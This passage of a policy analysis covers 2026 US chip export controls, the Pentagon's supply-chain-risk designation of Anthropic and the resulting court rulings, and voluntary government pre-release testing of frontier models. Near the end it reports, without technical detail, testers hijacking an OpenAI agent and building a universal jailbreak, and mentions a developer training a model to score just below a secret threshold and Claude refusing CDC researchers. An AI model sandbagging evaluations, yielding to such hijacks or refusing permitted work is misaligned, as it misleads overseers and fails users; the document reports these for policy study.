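None of the rule ever applied in practice, because BIS announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) records protests from industry and from American partners and allies in the months before. In June 2026, BIS placed controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models by letter, although its regulations still contained an unused general control on model weights, ECCN 4E091. BIS removed that control and its companion provision on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

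One president built a worldwide licensing system and the next abandoned it with an announcement. Neither needed Congress, which fits Wildavsky's account. The protests fit it less well, because interest groups on this subject are neither few nor unstable.

### The H20 and H200 licences

In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip in China. The company wrote off about $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. In July Nvidia said, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, that officials had promised to grant the licences. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales.

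That payment had a shaky legal basis. The Constitution forbids Congress from taxing exports, and ECRA forbids fees for licence applications. The government's best answer was that the companies had agreed to pay voluntarily. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that officials had not published a regulation to put the deal into effect. Meanwhile, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, so there was little revenue to share.

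In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a far more powerful chip. Months of lobbying by Huang had come first, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On 15 January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review, on these conditions:

- sales to China must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers
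- shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States
- Chinese buyers must screen their own customers
- an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

The last condition lets the government collect a 25 per cent tariff on chips made in Taiwan, because they must enter the United States before they go to China. A tariff on imports avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports. This tariff also rests on section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 rather than the emergency statute that the government relied on in the tariff case.

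BIS may not have enforced the buyer checks well. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* describes a *New York Times* investigation of one approved buyer, New Matrix. Reporters visited its listed address near Beijing and found an empty building. Corporate records tied its owners to a private equity firm that is under US restrictions. Two analysts told the newspaper they thought the company might be a front.

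Selling H200 chips to China required Beijing's consent as well as Washington's. On 14 July 2026 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China was admitting the chips case by case, and that buyers had to keep most of their American-approved allowance outside the mainland. By November several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

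On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, to China, and that its forecasts assumed no such sales. She gave no reason. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Huang had left the company the week before Kress's statement. On the day of the statement, the board set up a committee on national security and export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

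Nvidia influenced the policy but did not control it. The company got the H20 decision reversed and the H200 approved, and its redesigned chips got around two sets of limits. But Trump never granted its request to sell its more advanced Blackwell chips to China. The Chinese government probably did more to keep H200s off the mainland in 2026 than BIS did. In remarks relayed by The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise similarly said that China had largely refused delivery before Nvidia stopped shipping.

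### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting them. While BIS tightened its controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres there sold computing time to customers in China. The 2023 rule barred exports of chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but BIS had not stated that this covered a chip that stays in Malaysia and is used by a company in Beijing.

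A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers it. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule treats a data centre that will not name its customers as serving such companies. Data centres that already serve them above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for certain buyers.

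The politics behind the remote access rule were unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule and directing BIS to issue it. The law firm WilmerHale takes this as a sign of a split inside the government. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal that ended Huang's time at Nvidia. The officials who administer a policy instrument may disagree with those who want to use it, whereas Wildavsky wrote of the president as a single actor.

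BIS's legal authority over remote access is less secure than its authority over ordinary chip exports. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise companies that providing computing power was not subject to its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule always covered some of these arrangements, including any data centre that gives a Chinese company more than half of its computing power. It invites firms that read the rule differently to report themselves.

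BIS has a strong legal basis for asking an exporter, before a sale, what the buyer will use the chips for, because export controls have long covered end use. Its case is weaker when it treats a change of tenant in a Malaysian data centre as a "transfer" of the chips inside Malaysia. BIS's earlier advice would also make this reading less persuasive in court. But data centre operators have a strong reason not to sue, because BIS has warned that those who do not get a licence may "face future export restrictions", and without the next generation of chips they would soon have little to rent out.

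### What the controls do for safety

The conditions for H200 sales include laboratory tests of the chips and checks on who gets them, but they require no safety measures from the developers who use the chips. A Chinese developer could meet every condition and then use the chips to train a model without ever testing whether it could help with biological weapons.

Any safety benefit must therefore be indirect. Fewer chips in China may mean fewer frontier developers for governments to watch. A longer American lead would also give US developers more time for testing. A developer a year ahead of its nearest foreign rival could delay a release for two months of testing and still be first, which it couldn't do with a three-week lead. This is a serious argument, but the controls don't require developers to use their lead for testing, and a company with American competitors may feel just as hurried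 however far behind China is.

The drawback is that Chinese buyers turn to domestic suppliers, such as Huawei, when they cannot get Nvidia's chips or their government will not let the chips in. The United States cannot attach conditions to those suppliers' chips, and James reports that the suppliers now dominate the Chinese market.

The details of the November 2026 threshold matter for safety. Data centres can rent out up to 12 million TPP to Chinese companies without triggering the new control. With 16-bit numbers, that is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. If training runs achieve 40 per cent of that maximum, the customer gets about 3 × 10^17.

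- A model at Biden's general trigger, 10^26 operations, would take about 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or more than ten years.
- A biological model the size of ESM3, at about 10^24 operations, would take about 39 days.

The threshold is therefore strict for frontier language models but leaves ample room to train large protein models. That makes sense if the aim is to slow a rival's general progress in AI. An official who worried mainly about engineered pathogens would have chosen a different threshold or, as Biden's order did, set a separate one for biological data.

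Export controls could carry safety conditions. For example, BIS could license 20,000 chips for a data centre in Brazil only if the operator reports every training run above a set size and keeps customers' weights on secured machines. The Diffusion Rule's security conditions for weights came closest to this. Such conditions would fit ECRA well if they were meant to stop a foreign state from stealing a model or using it in weapons, but badly if they were meant to prevent an accident in an American laboratory, because the statute is about exports.

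Export controls are also limited by where developers train their models. Most frontier developers are American and do much of their training at home. BIS can attach terms to the chips they install in Malaysia or the Emirates, but a developer that trains its models in Texas, on chips it bought in the United States, needs no export licence for the hardware.

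## Government contracts as leverage: the Pentagon and Anthropic

A developer that export controls do not reach may still want to sell to the US government, which can set conditions like any other large customer. Agencies can write terms into contracts, decide which companies are eligible to bid, and exclude companies they consider a risk. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to use a contract term to remove two limits Anthropic had placed on the military's use of Claude, and excluded the company when it refused.

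### How the government steers its suppliers

Contract terms usually apply to the product the government buys. An agency buying a coding assistant could, for example, require incident reports on it.

Before selling AI for classified work, a developer has to meet security standards that no federal statute imposes on AI developers in general. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get the clearance it needed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

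The government ordinarily excludes a company from contracts by debarring it, typically for fraud or a serious failure to perform. The agency gives its reasons, hears the company's answer and then decides. Debarment usually lasts no more than three years.

Using contracts this way doesn't require a new law. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court said that the government, like a private buyer, may decide whom it deals with and on what terms. A 1949 statute also lets the president set policies for economical and efficient procurement. But courts do not accept every condition as a procurement policy. When President Biden required contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19, appeals courts in three regions sided with challengers. By that reasoning, an agency would face little legal risk in requiring tests of the model it is buying, but a presidential order that a contractor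 test every model it sells to anyone would be harder to defend.

This leverage depends on how much a company and its partners sell to the government. Anthropic's main Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company estimated that a full ban on work with federal agencies and defence contractors would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue, at least twenty times the agreement's annual value. Most of that loss would come through other companies. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm after the government acted, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. A developer could ignore the same threat if neither it nor its customers sold to the government.

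### The contract term in dispute

Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for the public, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

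In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Officials asked the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services, which extended the demand to Anthropic's competitors.

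Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. For instance, an agency might lawfully buy location records and use a model to profile everyone in a city. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

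The Pentagon answered that the law already limits what the military may do and that a supplier should not add its own limits. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said that at a December meeting Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to their limits if officials called the company in real time, but an officer facing an incoming missile might not have time to call.

Relations worsened after an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's part in a military operation. Michael took the question as a sign that the company might interfere. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that press reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

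On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the term. Otherwise, he said, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. He never used the Act. If he had, Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of its regular terms of sale, because the Commerce Department's rules for compulsory defence orders let a supplier refuse a buyer who will not meet those terms.

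Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that would have barred even an army boot supplier from using Claude to answer customer emails.

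### OpenAI's agreement for classified systems

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, terms that look much like Anthropic's two limits. But OpenAI had also agreed to let its models be used for "all lawful purposes", and the wording it published relied heavily on existing law and department policy to define prohibited uses. Within days, after criticism, it added a clause against intentional surveillance of Americans.

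OpenAI relied more on technical controls. It said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety filters and keep security-cleared OpenAI staff involved. In a memo to employees, Amodei called the reported safety layer "safety theater". OpenAI's defenders could reply that filters may stop a forbidden request, whereas Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude Gov, its version for national security customers.

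The Pentagon seems to have been willing to accept some restrictions, but it would not let a supplier forbid a lawful use.

### One company, two designations

On 3 March Hegseth made formal determinations under two statutes. The first, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that global supply chains left military networks open to attack. The second comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The statutes define supply-chain risk differently, and the differences decided the litigation.

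| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct | sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | sabotage, malicious functions, extraction of data or other manipulation |
| Court | federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Outcome by December 2026 | Anthropic won | the government won 2–1 |

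Neither procedure works like debarment. Under section 3252, the secretary may act without first hearing from the supplier, but must consult officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain this to Congress. FASCSA normally gives the supplier notice and a chance to respond. Hegseth skipped that step by declaring an urgent national security interest, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The department then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in their work for the department.

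The talks continued anyway. On 4 March, the day after the determinations, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

### The ruling in San Francisco

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. In San Francisco it argued that the government had punished it for speech, denied it a hearing and exceeded the statute. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. In the *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* she stressed that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed that the department could stop using Claude, so the case was about whether it could lawfully do more.

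On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Her constitutional reasons concerned speech and procedure:

- **Speech.** Amodei's public statements were protected by the First Amendment, and she found that they were a substantial reason for the punishment. Michael's own memo justifying the designation complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin replied that officials had shown no sign of distrust until the dispute became public.
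- **Procedure.** Anthropic had no chance to answer before the government acted, and in her view it could have cleared up a basic mistake. Michael had written that the company might disable Claude during a military operation. In court the government offered no evidence that Anthropic could reach a model once the military had installed it.

Lin also found that section 3252 did not fit the facts, because it concerns covert acts by an adversary and Anthropic had argued openly over contract terms. Hegseth had asserted that no less intrusive measure was available, but the record contained no discussion of such measures. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on all commerce with Anthropic.

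Anthropic lost one broad claim, that Trump's directive exceeded his authority under the separation of powers. Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy anything from the company.

### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while the case went on. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military procurement during the United States' war with Iran, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the argument in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao dwelt on how unpredictable AI models are, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

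Katsas and Rao upheld the designation on 25 September in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas's opinion relies on the word "manipulate". He reasoned that Anthropic deliberately manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that it did not matter whether the company did this openly or with "noble intentions". He saw no conflict with Lin's reading of section 3252, the older statute, because that section covers only an adversary, while FASCSA covers "any person".

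The majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two pieces of evidence that satisfied the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would violate its terms. Lin had treated what appear to be the same events as minor. The refusals came from the commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix them. She also noted Amodei's assurance that the company did not object to the operation.

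The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, concluding that Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it campaigned for AI safety, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The department had broken FASCSA's notice rules, but the judges considered the error harmless. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reasoning that FASCSA, like section 3252, requires malicious intent.

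### Where the case stands

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. According to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, the government opposed the request on 18 November and said the case raises no broadly significant legal question. The petition appears still pending in December 2026. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

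Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the section 3252 designation and the related orders, so civilian agencies may buy Claude. The FASCSA designation remains in force for Pentagon work. A defence contractor must remove Claude from that work if a contracting officer directs it to in writing, but it can keep using Claude for other customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to create trouble for contractors.

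### How strong each side's case is

The government's best argument is that elected leaders should control the armed forces, since voters can remove a president who uses weapons badly but have no say over a developer's usage policy. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's position, Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business. But he argues that a supplier on which the military depends should not keep control over lawful uses of its technology.

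That justifies buying from someone else, which Anthropic never contested. The designation needs a further justification, and the Pentagon has a reasonable one, because ending its own contract with Anthropic would not remove Claude from software that other contractors build for it. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael made this point on CNBC on 20 November, saying that if weapons makers cannot use Claude for their work, it is a risk to the supply chain. He also said that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development, but RedState lists this among the uses the company has permitted. The department might have solved the problem more simply by requiring in each contract that software work for all lawful uses. Lin found no sign that it had considered such alternatives, but the D.C. Circuit was satisfied that none would be adequate.

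Anthropic's retaliation claim is strongest against the broadest measures. Concern about Claude in weapons systems doesn't explain why the housing finance agency had to stop using it, or why a boot maker would have to. Trump and Hegseth also announced the punishment, in angry terms, before the department had completed the paperwork. The narrower FASCSA designation is harder to judge. Anthropic refused the contract term and criticised the Pentagon in the same few weeks, so the timing alone can't show which provoked Hegseth.

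On the statute, the government can point to the words "any person", which plainly cover American companies. Anthropic replies that "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and that courts often read a general term in light of the specific ones before it. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

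The majority's reading could also discourage AI safety measures. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a nerve agent. If that training counts as manipulation, many safeguards could meet part of the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. The secretary must still find a danger to national security, but courts will review that finding deferentially. A developer with large defence sales would have a reason to remove safeguards that might annoy the Pentagon, or at least to keep quiet about them. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 people who work on AI warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse.

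The same power could also strengthen safeguards. A later secretary could replace the "any lawful use" term with one that requires a human decision before every strike, or independent tests of each model before the military installs it. The secretary could do this without a vote in Congress, and so could a successor who wanted to drop the new term. The term might also do little for the public, because a developer can meet the government's terms with a separate version, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, and leave its commercial model unchanged.

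So far the pressure has not made Anthropic give up its two limits. The company went public on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion, with the FASCSA designation still in force. A smaller developer that earned most of its money from defence would probably have given in. The government also weakened its threat by continuing to rely on Anthropic's models. The Pentagon used them in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, and in April news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had started using Mythos, Anthropic's model with strong cyber capabilities.

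## Government testing of models before release

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to let the Commerce Department test their models before release, and three more developers joined in May 2026. The department was testing Anthropic's models even while the Pentagon was fighting the company over a contract term. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a second, partly secret scheme for models with strong cyber capabilities. Developers can decline to take part in either scheme.

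### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023. The institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release. They also covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

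In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the new name as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security". But Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the institute's core work, both before and after the renaming, as testing models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks.

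CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, and said it had renegotiated its two older agreements to match the new administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often hand over versions of a model with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can join the tests, some of which can take place in classified facilities.

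Testers need the version without safeguards because a refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent doesn't show whether the model is unable to answer or its safeguards blocked the answer. If the model is able to answer, someone could later get the instructions by stealing the weights or bypassing the safeguards. A thorough test therefore measures first what the model can do without safeguards, and then how hard they are to bypass. Testers in classified facilities can also compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons, which most private auditors cannot do.

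No statute establishes CAISI, and bills to do so had not passed by May 2026, so the executive can rename, redirect or close it. In June a White House directive curbed the centre's role, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### What the order of 2 June 2026 says

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after calling off the signing of a nearly identical draft in May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The Federal Register published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3, which covers frontier models, cites no particular statute and has little need for one, because its requests to developers are all voluntary.

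The section first requires officials to develop a classified benchmark that tests how well a model can carry out cyber operations. A model that scores above a set threshold is a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, had 60 days to set this up. The NSA's director decides whether a model meets this definition, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

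The order does not mention CAISI, even though it was already testing models before release. The order gives the Secretary of Commerce only a consulting role, through the director of NIST. The May draft left the secretary out of the consultations, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". News reports often describe this as 30 days before public release, which can come much later. Anthropic gave selected organisations an early version of Mythos in April 2026 and released a public version, with more safeguards, in June. Under the order's wording, the government's 30 days would have fallen before the April release.

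The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and BGR notes that some industry officials wanted 14. The length matters most when testers find a serious flaw. If they take three weeks to find it, a 30-day period leaves nine days to fix the model and test it again.

Trusted partners are organisations that get a covered model before everyone else. The aim is to give defenders a head start. A power grid operator, for example, could use the model to find and repair flaws in its software before an intruder has the same tool. The order would have developers "collaborate" with the government to choose these partners, but it sets no criteria.

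The choice of who gets early access is also worth money, because a bank that has it may be safer than its competitors for several months. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the provision could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. His concern had some basis. The NSA belongs to the Pentagon, which was in court with Anthropic at the time. Before the order, the White House had also opposed Anthropic's plan to extend the Mythos preview, then available to 50 organisations, to another 70. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the White House cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. Both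 are reasonable concerns, but an official could also cite them to favour one company over another.

The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials can do under that section. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including BIS's power over exports, which BIS used on Anthropic's models later that month. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue for a breach of the no-licensing clause itself, although it could still argue that officials had acted without statutory authority.

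### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials until 1 August to design a voluntary framework to put all this into practice. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said that officials had met the deadline but would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. On 4 August officials discussed it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds Google to the list and notes that the White House announced no agreements afterwards.

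The White House decided to show the framework only to participating companies, according to three people familiar with the discussions cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still unpublished when CBS News reported on it on 10 September. The order implies that the framework sets terms for confidentiality, security and intellectual property while the government has a model. The public does not know how high the threshold is, how the government chooses partners, whether an allied government could be one, or what officials do when a test reveals a serious danger.

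There is a good argument for keeping the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model on them, or train it to score just below the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which attacks worry the NSA most. This argument doesn't apply to the procedure, because the government could publish the deadlines, the terms of access and the criteria for partners without revealing any test questions. Nothing in the order prevents it from doing so. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by rules that are both secret and voluntary.

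Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standard, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from developers, so they could probably start quickly. They might catch technical errors in the standard, but the Pentagon sponsors those the Federation names, so they would be badly placed to resist its political pressure.

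### An imagined model, from submission to release

Suppose a company called Larkspur has trained Heron, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Larkspur plans to give it to 60 companies on 1 May and to the public in July. Based on the order's text, the process might go like this.

1. In February Larkspur asks the government whether Heron is a covered frontier model. It could decline to ask. Since Trump revoked Biden's reporting duty, the order leaves Larkspur free to keep Heron's existence to itself.
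2. The NSA runs its benchmark. Larkspur could refuse to supply a version without safeguards, which would make the test less informative. It may not lie, though, because a wilful false statement to a federal agency about something material is a crime even in a voluntary programme. The order sets no deadline for the result.
3. The NSA's director decides that Heron is covered. Larkspur could ignore this, because the designation imposes no duty. For the same reason it would struggle to challenge the decision in court, where companies can normally contest only agency actions with legal consequences.
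4. On 1 April the government gets access for 30 days. Larkspur could offer ten days or none, since the order sets a maximum and no minimum. If Larkspur has an agreement with CAISI, biologists there might test Heron in the same month.
5. Officials object to five of the 60 companies. The order gives them no veto, so Larkspur could include all 60.
6. On 20 April testers find a simple way past Heron's safeguards and ask Larkspur to delay the release by two weeks. It could release Heron on 1 May anyway. To stop it, the government would need a power from outside the order, such as an export licence requirement.
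7. In July Larkspur releases Heron to the public. The order requires no further step.

Larkspur could therefore refuse at nearly every stage without violating the order. If it had signed an agreement under the framework, refusing halfway through might breach that agreement, and the consequences would depend on terms only the participants have seen.

Larkspur might still agree to take part. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) expects that participation may become an industry norm, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that developers consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules. The Next Web argues that secret thresholds and a government preview together make "a de facto gating mechanism". That seems about half right. A secret threshold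 can't hold back a release on its own, but Larkspur would know that the same administration can impose export licences and withdraw federal contracts, and had recently done both to Anthropic. A developer with little foreign or government business would have less to fear from those measures.

### Who does the testing

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. CAISI's budget is a tenth of the maximum Anthropic could have earned each year from its main Pentagon agreement. The article calls the centre "tiny" but gives no staff count. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, the budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

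By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. If all of them came after the first agreements, it managed about two a month. The new framework might not add an impossible load. Suppose that six developers each submit a covered model every three months, and that each gets the full 30 days:

24 models a year × 30 days ÷ 365 days ≈ 2 models under test at any time

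But developers often release models within days of their rivals, so the testers might have five models to test one week and none the next. The calculation also leaves out the work of deciding which models are covered.

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration removed Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, after four days in the job. White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his equity in the company to take the post. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. In November the centre still had no permanent director. It also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

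Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and attention, and both could happen. The centre had stopped publishing its research by August, when members of Congress began asking why. Without published results, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether anyone has softened the findings.

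The other agencies' capacity is difficult to judge. The NSA's budget is classified. CISA has nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, and the administration has proposed cutting about 867 more positions, according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. These cuts could weaken the trusted-partner scheme in particular, because the order relies on CISA to help small utilities and rural hospitals access AI tools for defence.

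### What testing has changed

The clearest published case is CAISI's testing of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI's testers had found two new security flaws in it. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites they were logged in to. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had seen the product early but found the flaws after its release.

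Anthropic described a similar case that month. American and British government testers had built a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards that works for almost any request. In response, Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards instead of only blocking that method.

These improvements show that government testers can find flaws that well-funded companies miss. But they were easy to secure, because OpenAI and Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to fix the flaws and could do so without delaying a product. The AI Safety Institute's reports on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both from late 2024, came out after those models were already on sale. Neither developer is known to have changed its release plans because of the reports.

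In 2026 the government affected releases through more than voluntary testing. It used export controls to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market in June, then worked with Anthropic on stronger security before the models returned. OpenAI also worked closely with officials before it launched GPT-5.6 in July, first to a limited group. Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model that month, but nobody has reported that this changed the model or its release date.

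There is no published case of a developer voluntarily holding back a frontier model because of what government testers found. Such cases may have happened without becoming public, since developers have little reason to announce that a product was unsafe and CAISI no longer publishes its reports.

### What a cyber threshold leaves out

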